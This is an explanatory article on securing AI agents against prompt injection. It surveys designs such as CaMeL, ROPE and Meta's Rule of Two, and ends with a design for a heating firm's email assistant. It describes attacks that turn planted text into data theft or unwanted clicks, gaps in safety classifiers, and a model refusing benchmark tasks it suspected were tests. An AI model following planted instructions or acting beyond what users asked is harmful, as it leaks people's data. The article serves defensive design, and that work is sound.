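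*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ordinary software do more of the checking. Its system starts with a table of every tool that can change something and every input through which an attacker could do harm. Somebody checks this table once. For each new request, a model that sees only trusted text decides where the values for those inputs may come from. The permitted sources can include the request itself, the user's protected records and an authenticated sender whom the user named. If the user tells the agent to follow Alice's email, the agent may use a value from Alice's verified account, but not one from a stranger's message signed "Alice". Ordinary software then checks that each value appears in a permitted source.

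This spares the user from writing rules, but the model may still choose the wrong rule when a request is ambiguous. And if a criminal takes over Alice's account, messages sent from it will still pass the check.

CaMeL also requires engineering work. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that CaMeL replaces the usual cycle of tool calls with its own interpreter, so a company can't add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the software that runs the agent.

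### Tasks whose next step depends on what is read

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it can plan for the possibility that a meeting was cancelled, but it can't respond to something it didn't foresee.

Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, spread across shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

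CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent was useless because it completed no tasks.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that would be difficult for CaMeL, and a newer model might have anticipated more of the obstacles. But the problem is real, because people often ask an assistant to deal with whatever is in an email or on a web page.

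One response is to let the planning model open a hidden value when it needs to, as in FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the software blocks consequential actions or refers them to a person. The agent can therefore read a surprising email and report what it contains, but needs approval to act on it. The paper reports only a modest loss of usefulness compared with undefended agents.

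ROPE checks only the values and doesn't fix the plan in advance. With ROPE, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defense, and the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. That is a far better balance than CaMeL achieved on these tasks. In exchange, Ma and colleagues give up control-flow integrity, so text from a stranger can still influence which tools the agent uses and in what order, as long as the sensitive values come from permitted sources. They also exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply.

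#### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking has the same difficulty at every step, because it must find a button before it can click it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. A quarantined model looked at the screen and answered questions that determined which branch to take. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the design.

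Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack it, which they call branch steering. The attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the quarantined model locates the advertisement, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site, all without the agent departing from its plan. A policy to prevent this is hard to write because the same click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is underneath it. The researchers tested cross-checks between the screenshot, the page's code and a second model, but these rely on judgement and give no guarantee.

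### Systems of several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, where one receives the request and passes parts of it to specialists. In October, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that securing each agent with CaMeL does not make the whole system secure.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, and both agents treated the instruction as data and followed their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

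The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also proved that if agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's results to another, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source will lack control-flow integrity for some requests.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels for passing work to other agents. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. In the Slack example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send some content to a recipient, with the summary in a separate variable.

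They tested this without any policies on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialist agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without these defences, but the attacks were fixed in advance.

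The cost in completed tasks varied greatly between models:

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it detected a test of prompt injection. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

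Stronger models' scores generally drop less, probably because their plans allow for more of what might happen. This is some reason to expect the drop to keep shrinking. The trend is uneven, though. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by eight percentage points and Fable 5's by about 20.

Most of the failures happened because an agent needed a step it hadn't planned. Others were harder to spot. When a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

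Multi-CaMeL also covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or message each other as equals would need labels on everything they exchange, and nobody has yet shown that the guarantee holds for them.

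## What to settle before an agent gets private data

Few companies will rebuild an agent around a design like CaMeL. Most will connect a finished product to the accounts they already have, so their main decision is how much that product may read and do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

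- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change state, for instance by editing a record, or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, either through human approval or through "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's rule builds on the lethal trifecta, Willison's test for data theft. It expands the third part, the ability to send data out, to include the ability to change state. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records, but can't send anything out, fails Meta's rule even though it passes the trifecta test.

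### Giving up one property

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding the user's inbox. Giving up any one property would stop the attack, at a price:

| Property given up | Meta's design | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It ignores everyone else, and a friend's account can be stolen |
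| Private data | The assistant works in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it | It can't help with real mail |
| Power to act | The assistant emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has to maintain a list or read the drafts |

Meta's other designs mostly restrict a property instead of removing it. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal details, but a person confirms each booking, and the assistant never opens a web address that it composed itself. An internal coding agent can change production systems, but software filters what the agent reads by author. These designs fail if an attacker can get around the restriction, as with the allowlist in EchoLeak.

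An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the web pages are still in the context window.

If an agent with persistent memory saves a note from a stranger's email, every later session that loads the note also contains untrusted input. A company that relies on the rule therefore has to switch memory off or treat every saved note as untrusted unless it knows who wrote it.

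### Untrusted input and the power to act

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice then available, but soon noticed a problem with Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, one that reads public comments and can edit a company's website might publish whatever a commenter wanted.

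Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, even one without private data. The website would count as sensitive, so this agent would have all three properties and need supervision. An agent without the second property could act freely only where nothing important was at stake, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

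The reply makes the rule consistent, but someone now has to decide which systems are sensitive, which is easy to get wrong. Ayzenberg also defined the systems that matter by their importance to the agent's user, but an agent with an empty email account and no private data could still send spam to thousands of strangers. Meta lists spam, ordinary mistakes and false information in the agent's answers among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

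### Privileges that fall to the author's level

David C of the NCSC quotes a different rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't use a company's internal tools, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

This rule addresses Willison's objection. A random commenter has no right to edit the website, so an agent loses that right once it reads his comment. The rule also allows for degrees of trust, since an agent that reads a colleague's message could keep whatever access the colleague has.

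Taken literally, though, the rule is very strict. A stranger can't read the user's inbox, so an assistant that opened a stranger's email would have to lose access to the rest of the inbox, even if it was only summarizing that email for the user. The restriction would last as long as the email stayed in the context window. An agent that read messages from several people would keep only the access they all share, which would be almost nothing if there were many senders. Handling each message in a separate session avoids this, but then the agent can't compare messages.

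Least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs, would limit the agent further. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody can set these permissions in advance, because they depend on a request the user hasn't made yet. If the user then asks for something else, the safest course is to clear the context window and work out new permissions, but the agent loses what it has learned.

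### The NCSC's practical steps

David C puts secure design ahead of attempts to block malicious text, and considers deterministic safeguards the most important protections. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but he is wary of blocklists of known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

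He advises organisations to log enough to notice failed tool calls, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so these failures may give early warning.

He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He gives no threshold, and probably couldn't, since a false summary that would be a nuisance to one business may be a disaster for a hospital. But the advice gives a security team grounds to refuse a project instead of adding another filter and hoping it works.

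He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which led to about a decade of data leaks before safer defaults became common.

### OpenAI's customer-service worker

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks used to deceive people. One attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, looked like routine office correspondence. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request. Filters usually miss such messages because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

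OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker but expects some customers to deceive him anyway, so software caps the refunds he can give and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would work under, and building those for the agent.

An agent needs tighter limits than a person because every copy of it can fall for the same message on the same afternoon, whereas a worker who has been fooled once may be suspicious the next time. A cap on each refund the agent issues should therefore come with a cap on the daily total.

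OpenAI decides where to put controls by looking for sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. In EchoLeak, the source was the stranger's email and the sink was the request for an image. Under the Rule of Two, a designer counts the properties of the whole agent, whereas with this method they trace each route from a source to a sink. They can keep both the source and the sink if there is a reliable control between them.

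### Checking outgoing links

Safe Url, OpenAI's safeguard for one common sink, tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. A web address can carry such information, as in OpenAI's example of a link to a car-search service that also reveals that the user lives in London.

A list of trusted sites is a weak defence, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), because a trusted site may redirect the browser to another one. A strict list also produces many false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings. OpenAI uses an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT directs the agent to try something else or warns the user before the link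 opens.

An address containing one user's secrets is unlikely to be in the index already. EchoLeak's image request went through an approved Microsoft service, but the same check would probably have stopped it because the complete address was new.

The guarantee covers only data in the address that the agent fetches. It doesn't cover text the agent posts on a site, as in the Comet case, or make a page's content trustworthy. The product also has to apply it everywhere it opens links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, that the blog's author later found ways around it, and that the macOS and iOS apps had lacked it.

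### How carefully people approve

Meta's rule, Safe Url and most browser agents fall back on asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best evidence on how well this works. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

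Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers instead of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both a person and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

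The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its product works better than manual approval. But the gap is very large, and real users' settings suggest that they tire of prompts too. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

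People seem to give more thought to an occasional question about something they understand than to a stream of technical prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of the plan rejections were probably about taste and not danger.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode pairs prompt injection probes with a classifier that can block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review by the classifier.

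The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach it directly, and neither can a compromised agent's claims that an action is safe. If the agent tries to send secret keys to an outside server, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for that, regardless of what prompted the attempt. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user, or stop if nobody is there.

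In the original tests, the classifier made these mistakes:

| Test set | Actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In a later round of testing, Apollo Research wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and this work reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

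Whether auto mode counts as the "reliable means of validation" that Meta requires depends on the action. It probably checks the hundredth routine command of the day better than a tired person would. For irreversible actions, a miss rate of several per cent is too high, because an attacker may be able to find the cases it misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advised using the feature in isolated environments.

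### Industry and government guidance

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends using both deterministic controls and probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. It describes Meta's proposal as one option that may suit higher-risk uses, and advises companies to weigh it against usability. But it also describes the proposal as a ban on combining the three parts of the lethal trifecta, which doesn't include changes of state, although Meta's proposal does. A company that followed the brief's version could let an agent read strangers' emails and delete customer records unsupervised.

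The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing its guidance on agent security. In January, it asked for comments to inform "voluntary guidelines" (NIST, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters also wanted help putting those principles into practice.

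The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) defines terms and classifies attacks and mitigations to support later standards and practice guides. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December. A separate document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is also voluntary, and its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed.

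These documents are all voluntary for a company that deploys an agent. Meta writes that agents "must" follow its rule, but developers can choose whether to adopt it. The NCSC's post, the Forum's brief and OpenAI's guides are advice. A customer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract. Existing law also applies. In the UK and the EU, data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, whether a person or an agent handles it.

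The bodies agree that model training and filters are not enough. They disagree more about supervision. Meta currently prefers conventional software limits and human approval, and treats oversight by other AI systems as research. Anthropic has made AI oversight the default. The Forum worries that approval prompts can create an "illusion of oversight" but leaves open what should replace them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against relying on a review model alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. That is the safest position for private data because it doesn't depend on the review model's accuracy.

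OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist deception better than a person, though it may not always be affordable to run. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. Both recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do, so a company choosing permissions this year doesn't need to decide who is right.

### An assistant for a small firm

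Suppose the owner of a heating company with eight employees wants an assistant to sort mail in the shared inbox, answer customers, book visits in the calendar and update customer records. That job involves all three of Meta's properties.

The review begins with everything the assistant would read and who could have written it:

| Input | Possible authors | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A typed request | An employee, who may have pasted in a customer's words | Follow it, but not instructions in the pasted text |
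| Outside email and attachments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Email from a colleague | The colleague, anyone he forwards, or a thief with his password | Untrusted |
| Calendar entries | Employees, and anyone who can send an invitation | Untrusted if an outsider could have written the text |
| Customer records | Employees, and customers who fill in the website's contact form | Untrusted wherever there is free text |
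| Tool descriptions and errors | The software's suppliers | Information about the tool only |

The customer records are the easiest to misjudge because they look internal, but a stranger can add text to them through the contact form.

Next, the owner sorts the data by the harm a leak would cause:

| Sensitivity | Data | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Prices, opening hours, free appointments | Almost none |
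| Medium | Names, addresses, boiler models, visit times | Loss of privacy, and more convincing scams |
| High | Door codes, bank details, payroll, login codes, password-reset emails | Burglary, fraud or the loss of other accounts |

Login codes and password resets arrive in the inbox, so an agent that can read the whole inbox may also be able to get into the firm's other accounts, as happened in the Comet demonstration.

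Finally, the owner sorts the actions by how easily someone could reverse them:

| Reversibility | Actions |
|---|---|
| Easy | Labelling a message, saving a draft, making a provisional booking |
| Possible, with some trouble | Moving a confirmed visit, changing a phone number in a record |
| Impossible or unreliable | Sending an email, inviting an outsider to a calendar event, making a payment, deleting a record permanently |

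A calendar invitation belongs in the last row because it sends text to someone outside the firm. OpenAI adds that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop those records from leaking by another permitted route. The firm therefore has to limit what the assistant reads as well as what it sends.

#### Splitting the work

The firm can divide the assistant into three parts, each with its own context window and access:

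| Part | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter | One incoming message | Choose a category from a list and report a requested date |
| Scheduler | The category, the date and the calendar's free slots | Make a provisional booking |
| Drafter | One message and part of that sender's customer record | Save a draft reply |

The scheduler never sees the customer's own words, and software rejects any output from the sorter that isn't a listed category or a valid date. A malicious email could still cause a false booking, as could a phone call.

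Under the rule of falling privileges, the drafter can open only the record that software has matched to the sender. If the sender tricks the drafter, the draft can reveal little beyond what he already knows about himself. Door codes and employees' private remarks still have to be kept from the drafter, because someone else may have taken over the customer's email account. If the mail server can't verify the sender, the drafter gets no record.

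#### Removing, confirming and logging

None of these jobs requires payroll, bank details, web browsing or permanent deletion, so the owner should remove that access. Software should divert login codes and password resets to a mailbox the assistant can't open. The assistant's summaries should appear as plain text, with no images or clickable links, and persistent memory should stay off.

An employee confirms each reply before it is sent. The screen should show the real recipient, the full text and any attachments, taken from the mail software, not the model's description. Reviewing a draft is more like reviewing a plan than approving a command, so employees may read it more carefully. They can still miss a false bank account number in a well-written reply, so software should reject any draft that contains payment details. An employee must also confirm any change to a confirmed visit's time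 or a customer's contact details, with the old and new values shown side by side.

OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, the relevant context, each tool call and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The firm should store references to messages instead of complete copies where it can, so that the log doesn't become another collection of private data. Repeated blocked calls should alert the owner or the firm's IT contractor, since few small businesses have anyone who reads logs every day.

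A firm of this size will probably buy its assistant rather than build one, so the owner can use this design to decide what to ask suppliers. Can the firm limit which folders and record fields the assistant reads? Can it switch off sending, links and memory? Can it export the logs? If a product needs the whole mailbox and sends email without approval, the owner should turn it down, or connect it only to a calendar that contains no text from outsiders.

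### Test results that would justify wider access

In the most important test, the tester assumes that an attacker has already fooled the model completely. The tester then uses the assistant's own credentials to try everything the assistant must not do, such as opening another customer's record, sending an email or reading payroll. Every attempt has to fail. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the result should be repeatable, and one success is reason enough to stop the rollout.

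The tester should also plant instructions in realistic emails and revise them after each failed attack. The results can help the owner choose between products, but even a very low attack success rate can't make up for a missing limit.

Human approval needs to be tested separately. The owner can tell employees to expect tests, then occasionally insert a draft with a wrong address or another customer's details, including late on a busy day. If employees approve many of these drafts, the firm shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

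Suppose the owner now wants replies to go out automatically, because employees have checked 300 drafts and found no serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes were 1%, the chance of 300 clean drafts in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

so a rate close to 1% is still plausible. At 40 replies a day, that would mean about two serious mistakes in a five-day week. To be similarly confident of no more than one a year, in about 10,000 replies, the firm would need roughly 30,000 clean drafts. Even those would show only how the assistant handles ordinary mail, not how it handles an attack.

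It is more practical to make the automatic action less dangerous:

| Wider access | Evidence the owner should want first |
|---|---|
| Send booking confirmations from a fixed template to the address on record | Every forbidden action failed, and 300 provisional bookings contained no error that a phone call couldn't fix |
| Let the drafter read earlier emails from the same customer | Tests with forwarded and mixed conversations exposed no other customer's details |
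| Send replies written by the model without review | More testing than a small firm could realistically do |
| Read payroll or login codes | None would be enough, because no task needs them |

The owner should repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, adds a tool or widens what an existing tool can do. The firm should also practise shutting the assistant down. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so the drill has to include both ending tasks and revoking credentials.
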